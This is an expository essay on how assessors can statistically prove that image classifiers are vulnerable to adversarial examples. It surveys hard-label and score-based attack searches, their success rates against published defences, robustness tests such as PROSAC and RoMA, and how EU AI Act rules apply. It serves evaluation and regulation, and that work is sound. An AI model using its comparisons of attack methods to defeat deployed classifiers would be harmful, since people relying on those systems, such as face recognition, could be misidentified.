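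*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies how few queries the best possible attacker needs. This attacker has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the population, the correct labels and the training method, but does not know the training data. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a rule for altering any input. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as someone who knew the model completely could cause. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker succeeds for 99% of training sets.

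The main lower bound on queries comes from a counting argument. With q yes-or-no answers, an attacker can arrive at no more than 2^q rules. Suppose no single rule works against more than one in a million of the models that training might have produced. Then 2^q rules together work against at most 2^q in a million, so an attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed against 99% of the models. The less predictable the borders between classes are, the fewer models any one rule works against, and the more queries the attacker needs.

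The bound depends heavily on the type of model. Głuch and Urbanke studied a toy task with points on two parallel line segments. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training example, so its border in one place reveals almost nothing about its border elsewhere. They proved that an attacker who wants a large enough share of the possible errors against this classifier needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. They expect two binary searches to be enough for a classifier with a straight border, however much training data it had.

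They also considered small neural networks that learn to tell two concentric spheres apart in d dimensions. For a simplified model of such a network's errors, they proved that the attacker needs a number of queries proportional to d. They estimated that about d² queries would be enough for the real network, because its border is an ellipsoid with about d² parameters. In earlier experiments they cite, such a network in 500 dimensions had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet half of all inputs were within a distance of 0.18 of an error. An assessor who tested that network only on random inputs would almost certainly not find these errors.

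Another theorem gives a lower bound on the number of queries, which rises with the model's accuracy. If a share η of inputs have an adversarial example and the ordinary error rate is r, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cr)) queries, where C is 1 if training is no more likely to produce errors at one input than at another. For η = 0.5, r = 10⁻²⁰ and C = 1, the bound is about 64 queries.

A bound of 64 queries gives a provider little assurance, because ordinary attacks use 500 or more on a single picture. The bounds also apply to an attacker who wants to find half of all possible errors, while an assessor needs only one witness, or enough of them to refute a stated rate. The counting argument also assumes yes-or-no answers, and soft labels reveal much more per query.

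More recent theory has improved the guarantees for search methods. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, analysed searches for the direction in which the border lies closest to the original picture. For an idealised version of their method, the bound on the excess over the shortest distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for a variant of Sign-OPT, an established search. The proof assumes that the distance to the border is a smooth, convex function of the direction, which need not be true of real networks. Under this assumption, a search cannot get stuck at a direction that is only locally the best.

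### What a failed search establishes

When a search ends without an adversarial example, the assessor knows that the model labelled the queried inputs correctly. Any wider conclusion depends on how reliably the search finds adversarial examples when they exist.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's obscurity to an attack as the adversarial risk that the attack misses, which is the true risk minus the measured risk. If every error counts equally, this is roughly the vulnerability rate minus the attack success rate. A provider can lower the attack success rate either by making the model more robust or by making its adversarial examples harder to find, and we can't tell which has happened from the success rate alone.

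Uesato and colleagues found that several published defences had mostly done the latter. PixelDefend, which shifts a picture towards typical training pictures before classifying it, appeared to keep 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but a stronger attack cut this to below 10%. On ImageNet at 2/255, a defence that removes noise from the picture fell from 75% to 0%, and one that randomly alters the input fell from 36% to below 1%. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, started lower than PixelDefend on CIFAR-10, at 47%, but stayed close to that figure under the stronger attack.

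The stronger attack, SPSA, is a score-based search that estimates the gradient by shifting all the pixel values at random, so an outsider who can see the model's soft labels could run it too. Uesato and colleagues explain that a defence can look strong because it hides the gradient, or because its developers tested it only with examples transferred from a different model.

Results still depend heavily on the choice of search. Xu and colleagues ran several hard-label searches against CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and up to 10,000 queries for each. A search succeeded if the altered picture lay within a set ℓ2 distance of the original. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that distance is about 12, twice the ℓ2 length of a change of 4/255 to every value. Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of the pictures, and PARS-OPT, which uses two surrogate models to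 guide its search, succeeded on 78.8%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much evidence of robustness a failed Sign-OPT search provided. At least 78.8% of the pictures were vulnerable. Sign-OPT failed to break 80.6% of the pictures, including vulnerable ones that made up at least 59.4% of the total. So a picture had at least a 79% chance of being vulnerable before the search, and still had at least about a 74% chance after surviving 10,000 queries. Sign-OPT's success rate rose only from 15.2% to 19.4% between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, and an assessor might easily have wrongly concluded from this slow progress that few vulnerable pictures remained.

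Choosing a search because it did well elsewhere is risky, since it may do badly on the network being assessed. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) compared five hard-label searches on ImageNet, with 30,000 queries per picture. Judged by the distances it reached over the whole run, CGBA was the best of the five on VGG-16 and on a vision transformer, but the worst on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. To give a failed search any weight, an assessor needs to know how often that search finds examples that exist, and a rate measured on one network may be badly wrong for another.

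Running several searches and keeping the closest example for each picture is better than running one, but it can still miss much closer examples. Duwe and colleagues ran five searches, including their new method, DACES, and found adversarial examples at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.44. The other four searches alone reached only 2.26. An assessor who had run those four before DACES existed would have overestimated the average distance to an error by more than 50%.

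### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a system cannot examine it thoroughly. They consider many kinds of problem, including bias and dangerous capabilities, but much of their argument concerns the search for errors. Only part of the argument applies to proofs of failure.

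Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot support guarantees about a black-box system without additional assumptions, and the single-point classifiers confirm this. This is an objection to proofs of safety, but Casper and colleagues accept that black-box methods can show that failures exist by finding inputs that trigger them.

Their argument about efficiency does apply here. Someone with the weights can compute the exact gradient, which a black-box search may need thousands of queries to estimate, and can also run every black-box method. An assessor without the weights will probably find fewer witnesses and report a valid lower bound that is further below the true vulnerability rate. This matters little when almost any search finds an error, but a weak search may fail to refute a provider's claim that at most 30% of its model's correct answers are vulnerable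 when the true figure is 40%.

Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results depend on which queries the evaluator chooses, and that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the flaw. Such a correction can hide errors but cannot produce a witness against a robust model. The choice of queries matters more for rates, which are valid only if the assessor drew the pictures at random.

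Another complaint is that outsiders cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, but this can be an advantage when proving a failure. If an assessor computes an adversarial example from the weights, the provider can object that a filter in the finished product would have caught it. The provider cannot say this if the assessor sent the example through the product's own interface. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a similar point in favour of black-box audits, whose results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it does not contradict Casper and colleagues.

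Casper and colleagues are also right that black-box tests are little help with repairs. A witness does not show which part of the model is at fault, and training on the failing inputs may not fix the underlying problem. But a proof of failure does not have to identify the cause, and the provider has the weights and can look for it.

A failed attack does not prove robustness, even when the assessor has more access to the model. Uesato and colleagues showed that attacks that follow the gradient can fail because the gradient is obscured, even though the model is not robust. But an assessor who has the weights can also run a verifier, which may settle whether the model is robust. An assessor who has found nothing by querying the model therefore has good reason to ask for more than query access. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that would not require the provider to hand over the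 weights, in which the assessor's programs run on the provider's servers and can use the model's internals but not copy them.

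## How does one get from single examples to a verdict on the whole model?

A witness proves that a model fails near one picture. People who rely on the model want to know how often it could fail on the pictures they give it, so an assessor has to estimate the vulnerability rate from a random sample.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate is meaningful only as an estimate of a quantity in a defined population. The tester must say which inputs the rate covers, what the attacker may do and what counts as a success. The paper studies attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, but these requirements also apply to image classifiers. The tester must also say what is being counted. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the rate is 2% per attempt, but 64% per input if the tester makes 50 attempts on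 each input and counts any success.

Before sending a query, the assessor should therefore write down:

- the population, such as all the pictures in a named collection that the model labels correctly
- the radius and the norm
- the number of pictures and the method of drawing them at random
- the search and its query budget

The assessor could change the search midway without overstating the vulnerability rate, because no search can find witnesses for more pictures in the sample than have them. Extra queries on pictures without a known witness can only bring the count closer to the true number. Comparing two models does require a fixed search, since otherwise one may look worse only because the assessor searched it more thoroughly.

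### Sixty witnesses in a hundred pictures

Suppose a contract allows a vulnerability rate of at most 40% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The assessor draws 100 correctly classified pictures at random and finds witnesses for 60 of them. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, the vulnerability rate is then at least 51.3%, with 95% confidence.

The assessor can also present this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the vulnerability rate is at most 40%, the contract's limit. If the rate were exactly 40%, a random sample of 100 would contain 60 or more vulnerable pictures only about 4 times in 100,000, and a lower rate would make that even less likely. The assessor therefore rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the model exceeds the limit. At the usual 5% level, 49 witnesses would have been enough. With 48, the probability is about 6%, so the assessor could not reject the null hypothesis.

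This verdict covers only the population the assessor sampled. If the collection contains studio photographs but customers send blurred ones from their phones, the assessor has to sample the customers' photographs to draw firm conclusions about the model in use.

### Hand-picked pictures and a convenient radius

Suppose the assessor instead attacks the 100 pictures in a collection of 10,000 about which the model is least confident, and again finds 60 witnesses. The formula still gives 51.3%, but that figure is now meaningless. The witnesses prove only that at least 60 of the 10,000 pictures, or 0.6%, are vulnerable.

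The result can also be biased without any such sorting. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimated that a CIFAR-10 network would confidently mislabel about 2.9% of random alterations to pictures of cats, but only 0.6% for trucks. An assessor who happened to choose many cats would make that network look worse than it is.

An assessor who wants to know how bad the worst cases are can reasonably search for the weakest pictures, but that search can't supply a vulnerability rate. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that an average robust accuracy gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack, and proposes an audit that looks for them.

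Choosing the radius afterwards causes a different problem. An assessor who finds 20 witnesses at 8/255 and then widens the radius until there are 60 is moving towards a test that no model can pass. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A model gives that grey picture a single label, so at this radius even a perfect classifier would count as failing on every picture from the other classes, which is about 90% of CIFAR-10.

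The choice of radius and norm can also change which of two models looks better. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) therefore recommends reporting a curve that covers every radius. An assessor can put a lower bound under the whole curve at once by using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. For 100 pictures and 95% confidence, the bound is the observed share minus 12.2 percentage points at every radius. Wherever the count reaches 60, the vulnerability rate is at least 47.8%. That is 3.5 points lower than the bound for a radius fixed in advance, because this bound allows the assessor to choose the radius afterwards.

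### Why zero witnesses prove so little

Because a search can miss witnesses, the attack success rate can only understate the vulnerability rate. If an assessor finds no witnesses in 100 pictures, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on how often *this search* would succeed across the population is 3.0% at 95% confidence, but the vulnerability rate could still be 100%.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting failed attacks on text classifiers together with the search that produced them. Searches can be expected to miss witnesses for a theoretical reason. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), common attacks work by increasing a stand-in for the classification error, and the input that maximises the stand-in may not be one the model gets wrong.

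Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for the weight of a clean result. Suppose a search would succeed on a random input with probability q₁ if the model were bad and q₀ if it were acceptable. After n failures, the odds that the model is bad change by a factor of

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose a bad model has a vulnerability rate of 50% and an acceptable one 10%. If the search finds 90% of the witnesses that exist, then q₁ is 0.45 and q₀ is 0.09, and ten clean pictures cut the odds that the model is bad by a factor of about 150. If the search finds only 2% of the witnesses, a hundred clean pictures cut those odds by a factor of 2.2, and an assessor seldom knows which kind of search they have.

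### PROSAC: a test for safety, and the same test turned round

In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed a test for a provider who wants to show that a model withstands a particular attack. They define the adversarial risk as the probability that the model labels a random input correctly and the attack then makes it err. An attack has settings, such as the number and size of its steps, and the maximum adversarial risk, R*, is the risk under the most damaging settings. The radius and norm stay fixed, because nobody could limit the risk from an attacker who can make changes of any size.

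Feng and colleagues call a model (α, ζ)-safe if the test has at most probability ζ of declaring that R* is at most α when R* is actually higher. Here α is the tolerated risk and ζ the accepted chance of error. Taken literally, this definition describes the test's reliability rather than the model, but in practice a model counts as safe when it passes the test.

The null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, so R* > α. For each attack setting, the tester runs the attack on n random inputs, records the share R̂ that it breaks, and computes

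p = min{ exp(−n·h(R̂, α)), e·P[Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉] },

where Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n trials with probability α, and h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). A small p means that an unsafe model would rarely have done so well. The tester takes the largest p over all settings and declares the model safe if it is no more than ζ.

Trying every setting is slow, so Feng and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which predicts p for untried settings from the results so far and then tries one where p may be high. To allow for an incomplete search, their proof requires p to be somewhat below ζ. It also assumes that p varies smoothly with the settings. A provider needs the margin below ζ because missing the most damaging setting would make the test too lenient, but an assessor trying to refute a claim does not, because any setting that refutes it is enough.

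Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. Ignoring the allowance for an incomplete search, a model passes if no setting breaks more than 80 of the 1,000 pictures. Among the nine models they tested, larger models did better than smaller ones, and vision transformers did better than ResNets.

Failing this test does not prove that a model is unsafe. If a model's true risk is 8.5%, which is below the tolerated 10%, the attack will break more than 80 pictures about seven times in ten. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method controls only the chance of wrongly declaring a model safe and can be too cautious.

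To prove non-robustness, an assessor has to swap the hypotheses. The null hypothesis becomes that the risk is at most 10%, and the assessor rejects it if the attack breaks more pictures than would be likely if it were true. With 1,000 pictures and a 5% chance of error, the assessor needs at least 117 broken pictures to reject it. If the attack breaks between 81 and 116, neither test is conclusive.

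Reporting the worst of many settings would give the swapped test many chances to succeed by luck. The assessor can avoid this by counting each picture once if at least one setting produced a witness. The count then gives a lower bound on the share of all inputs that the model labels correctly but that have an adversarial example. This share equals the ordinary accuracy times the vulnerability rate.

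This way of counting also shows a gap in PROSAC's definition of safety. R* is defined for an attacker who uses one setting for every picture, but a real attacker can try several on each. Suppose two settings each break 70 pictures, with no overlap. Each count is below 80, so the model passes as safe at 10%. Yet 140 pictures have witnesses, more than enough to refute the claim that at most 10% of inputs are both correctly classified and vulnerable.

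### RoMA and gRoMA: how often does random change cause an error?

RoMA, the method that Levy and Katz used for the cats and trucks, instead estimates the probability that a *random* change within the radius makes the model err with high confidence. They had in mind scratches on a camera lens and faulty data transmission, and explicitly excluded malicious attackers.

RoMA needs soft labels. For each picture, it makes about 1,000 random alterations and each time records the highest score of any wrong class. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it applies the Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a suitable power to make the distribution more symmetrical, and checks again. If the second check also fails, RoMA returns no result.

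In one example, the wrong-class scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. Levy and Katz counted an error only if the wrong class scored above 0.6. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an estimated failure rate of about 4% under a normal distribution.

Fitting a curve lets RoMA estimate error rates too low to measure by counting errors in a small sample, but the estimate then depends on the curve. Without the transformation, only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures had normally distributed scores. With it, RoMA returned a result for 90.48% of the 10,000 at a radius of 0.04. Passing the normality check means only that 1,000 samples showed no clear departure from normality. It does not prove that the distribution is normal, just as failing PROSAC's test does not prove that a model is unsafe. The samples also provide little evidence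 about the far tail, where rare failures lie.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with an exact method on six small networks and found that the two agreed to within about one percentage point. The networks' true failure rates lay between 10.6% and 95.4%, so the comparison is good evidence that RoMA is accurate when failures are common, but it doesn't show that RoMA is accurate when failures are one in a million.

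In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended RoMA from single pictures to whole categories by averaging its scores over a sample. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they used 100 pictures per category and a radius of 0.04. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. But for aeroplanes they concentrated on pictures of a single airliner, the Airbus A320-200, so the top score is weak evidence about aeroplanes in general.

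Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz also reported that the chance of an error above five percentage points was below 0.16% in every category. This relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that no score can exceed. Every score lies between 0% and 100%, but with those limits and 100 pictures, the inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the average overstates robustness by five points. They got the 0.16% figure by using limits of five standard deviations on either side of the mean. A few very fragile pictures outside those limits would invalidate that figure, and a sample of 100 could easily miss them. Five points is also nearly 13 times the gap between the best and worst categories.

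### A threshold, a certificate and a re-test

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) have since proposed a two-stage scheme for using these tools in regulation. A competent authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes that the system must withstand. The developer then uses RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system receives a certificate only if that bound is no higher than the acceptable probability.

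Levy and Perl stress that others can test the claim such a certificate makes. Anyone with black-box access can sample the system again under the same conditions, and the new result "either confirms or defeats" the certificate. This is an advantage over paperwork that describes a development process, which nobody can refute by querying the model. But a re-test can also be inconclusive. If the authority permits a failure rate of 1% and the re-tester counts errors in 1,000 random draws, then at 95% confidence up to 4 errors would confirm the certificate, 16 or more would defeat it, and 5 to 15 would do neither.

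Their case study is the camera system of a car's automatic emergency brake. Borrowing a limit from aviation, they allow a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and thermal noise in the sensor:

w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ ≤ 10⁻⁹,

where Pᵢ is the probability of failure under a condition and wᵢ is how often the condition occurs. Thermal noise is always present, so its weight is 1. Levy and Perl describe the other weights only as high or low. If glare affected 1% of driving time and received a third of the budget, the system could fail in glare with a probability of at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁸.

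The study is a proof of concept and reports no measured failure rates. It also compares a probability per altered picture with a limit per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the same number means a very different failure rate per picture than per hour.

Meeting the limit would be extremely hard even if 10⁻⁹ applied to each picture. Showing by counting that a model meets it, at 99% confidence, would take about 4.6 billion random tests with no failures. Without narrower bounds on the scores, the inequality that Levy and Perl propose needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures to bring the margin of error down to 10⁻⁹. RoMA can produce an estimate from 1,000 samples, but on a normal curve, a value exceeded with probability 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 samples typically lies only a little over three above it.

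Refuting the certificate would be much easier. One error in 1,000 random tests would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at least 0.005%, about 50,000 times the permitted probability.

### Negligible random failure, certain deliberate failure

A model can meet even the 10⁻⁹ limit under random changes and still fail every time someone chooses the change deliberately. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, with weights of equal magnitude, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the sum is above or below a threshold. Suppose also that moving every value by half the permitted radius, each in the worst direction, brings the sum exactly to the threshold. An attacker who moves the values slightly further always changes the label.

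If each value moves at random by any amount within the radius, the movements largely cancel, and the sum would have to stray 48 standard deviations to reach the border. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of that is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶. If every picture in the population were this far from the border, the classifier would pass any feasible random test, yet its vulnerability rate would be 100%.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a general version of this for changes measured in the ℓ2 norm. To change the classifier's answer, a change in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as large as the smallest harmful change, where d is the number of input values. √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for an ImageNet picture of the usual size. The result holds for linear classifiers and for others whose borders do not curve too sharply, and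 they found that it was a good fit for the neural networks they tested.

Real networks show the same gap. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. Under random changes of up to 0.03 per value, its correct answers stayed correct 97.64% of the time. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. Training on randomly altered pictures raised the first figure to 99.12% but gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks. Networks trained on adversarial examples kept more than 99% of their correct answers under random changes and were 45% to 49% accurate under AutoAttack.

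A RoMA certificate and a witness can therefore both be valid for the same model. To refute the certificate, an assessor would have to draw random changes from the distribution it names and count the errors. If an assessor finds witnesses for 60 of 100 randomly drawn pictures, the provider cannot rebut that finding by showing that the model passed a test with random changes.

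## What do laws and standards require, and where would a proof of non-robustness count?

A model can pass a test with random changes to its input and fail against deliberate ones. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 covers both kinds of change, but it doesn't specify a radius, vulnerability rate or method of attack. A proof of non-robustness can therefore give the authorities a reason to investigate, but it seldom shows by itself that a provider has broken the law.

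### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The Act's robustness duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include recognising people by their faces, sorting job applicants and marking students' work. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment. A program that sorts holiday photographs is covered by neither annex, so its provider has no duties under Article 15, even if an assessor can easily fool it.

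Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars either. They belong to Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to Section B products under the Act as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Vehicle law is to include matching requirements later. An assessor who fooled the emergency-brake camera in Levy and Perl's case study would have to look for a breach in vehicle law.

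The official text, the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who try to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. It requires measures, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

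The EU AI Act treats scratches on a camera lens as a matter of robustness and adversarial examples as a matter of cybersecurity, though computer scientists would use the word robustness for both. An assessor who reports that a model "is not robust" should therefore rely mainly on the Act's cybersecurity paragraph. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude that both duties demand resilience against disruptions to performance, and try to connect the legal terms with those used in machine-learning research.

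That paragraph gives providers a lot of discretion, because its measures include detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them. A provider might leave a fragile classifier unchanged and block any customer who sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. A witness found through the product's own interface would show that the measure failed to stop one attack, but the provider could still argue that its overall level of protection was appropriate.

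*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no requirements from those that need a contextual assessment, including the thoroughness of robustness testing and the strength of cybersecurity protections. It lists a maximum fine for non-compliance of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Act does make providers choose their own numbers. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. An assessor can refute a provider's claim that "at most 40% of correctly classified pictures are vulnerable at 8/255", but not a claim of "state-of-the-art protection". An authority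 could reasonably ask whether the second phrase counts as a level at all.

### When the duties apply

Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. Providers of Annex III systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, Parliament and Council moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. They cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

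Many older systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A face-recognition system that first went on sale in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2029, and a witness found that year would not show a breach of Article 15. Redesigning the model in response could bring the system under the Act. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

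The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 15 and the provider's duty to correct faults but not the powers of national inspectors. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, an unofficial edition of the text, says the inspection procedure applies from 2 August 2026. In December 2026 an authority can therefore open an evaluation of a risky AI system, but it cannot yet find that the system breaches Article 15.

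### What the standards settle so far

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286:2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). That standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work, and creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15. The European standards bodies have been drafting separate standards on robustness and cybersecurity. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more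 openness about how these bodies develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, doubt that a general standard, even when finished, could fix a radius and a rate. They found that Article 15 sets general objectives but no parameters, metrics or acceptance thresholds, and that the standards then planned were still too general to supply them. They argue that testing robustness requires first specifying which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. For example, a filter that selects safe videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it also rejects harmless ones, while a shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms. An attack that makes the children's filter reject a harmless cartoon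 would matter much less than one that makes it accept a violent film, although both produce a witness.

Which changes matter also depends on how the model is used. Tamponi and colleagues note that deliberate attacks are a central concern for self-driving cars but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, more specific standards for each field, and a repository of tests and benchmarks that providers can add to.

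Their case against a single threshold is convincing. A radius of 8/255 has no meaning for text, and it would not cover a sticker on a road sign. But someone still has to choose the thresholds for each field, and a provider that chooses its own has a reason to be lenient. Levy and Perl propose giving that choice to a public authority. A repository of tests would also need regular additions from attackers.

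The existing international standards on neural network robustness mostly describe methods. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness, and lists performance measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Tamponi and colleagues call it highly generic and write that it was the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, for instance to prove that a network's output stays stable across a defined range of inputs. A witness inside that range disproves stability. A third part, still in preparation when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, should add tests and metrics.

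Tamponi and colleagues report that the 2021 document describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". If a regulator applied that definition literally, a single witness, or even a blank picture, would be enough to fail a system. The AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, which is far weaker, so an assessor cannot use the definition to show that one witness breaches the Act.

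Providers may also be able to meet the cybersecurity duty through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. Under a paragraph that Parliament and Council added to the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The manufacturer's declaration must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so the manufacturer can't simply leave out adversarial examples.

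An assessor may find the Cyber Resilience Act more useful than Article 15. From December 2027, it bars manufacturers from selling products with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities. Once an assessor has reported a witness, the manufacturer can no longer claim ignorance of it. The remaining dispute is whether an attacker could use the weakness under practical operating conditions, which is how the Act defines "exploitable". The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates that standard to 18 November 2026.

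### Before the system goes on sale

The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for every use in Annex III except biometrics, so for most of these systems only the provider has to test the product before selling it, and no outside body takes part. If the provider's own search finds more witnesses than its threshold allows, the provider has to improve the system or justify a different threshold. But the result can depend on which search the provider runs. Square Attack succeeded only 26% of the time on an ImageNet vision transformer, so a provider with a threshold of 30% could have passed that model by running no other search.

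Biometric systems get more scrutiny. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products, must examine the system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A provider that can rely only on the quality-management standard therefore needs an outside examination.

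Medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I go through the assessment that their own product law prescribes. Parliament and Council confirmed that this assessment includes the requirements of Article 15. They also clarified that a manufacturer need not involve a notified body merely because the product contains a high-risk AI system, if the product law allows a route based on harmonised standards. To use that route, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

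When a notified body does examine a system, the European Commission's *Annex VII* puts it in much the same position as the black-box assessor in earlier sections. The body receives the technical documentation and, where relevant, full access to the training, validation and test data. It may require the provider to run more tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of checking conformity have proved insufficient.

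This order of steps suits a search for failures. Finding a witness does not require the weights, so a notified body that finds enough witnesses by querying the system can refuse the certificate, giving detailed reasons. If it finds none, it can cite the limits on black-box certification described earlier to justify requesting the weights.

After issuing a certificate, the body periodically audits the provider and may retest certified systems during these audits. It can therefore try attacks invented after certification.

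### After the system is on the market

Suppose that in 2028 a stadium uses a face-recognition system to spot people it has banned. A researcher queries the system with 100 randomly drawn photographs that it handles correctly and finds witnesses for 60 of them.

The researcher could first write to the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has "reason to consider" that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the instructions give a maximum vulnerability rate of 40%, the researcher's result is such a reason, because it shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 51.3%. If they give no maximum, the provider can more easily reply that its protection is appropriate. If the provider learns that the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate the causes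 and inform the authorities.

The researcher could also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale. Article 85 gives this right to anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The European Commission's *Article 79* requires the authority to evaluate a system when the authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

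A changed label alone may not meet that condition. If small changes make the stadium's system miss a banned visitor, the harm depends on what that visitor does, whereas if they make it identify an innocent visitor as banned, security staff may detain the wrong person. The researcher would therefore do better to submit targeted examples that cause this misidentification, even though they are harder to find. The authority would also want to know whether anyone could make such changes to the pictures the stadium's cameras take.

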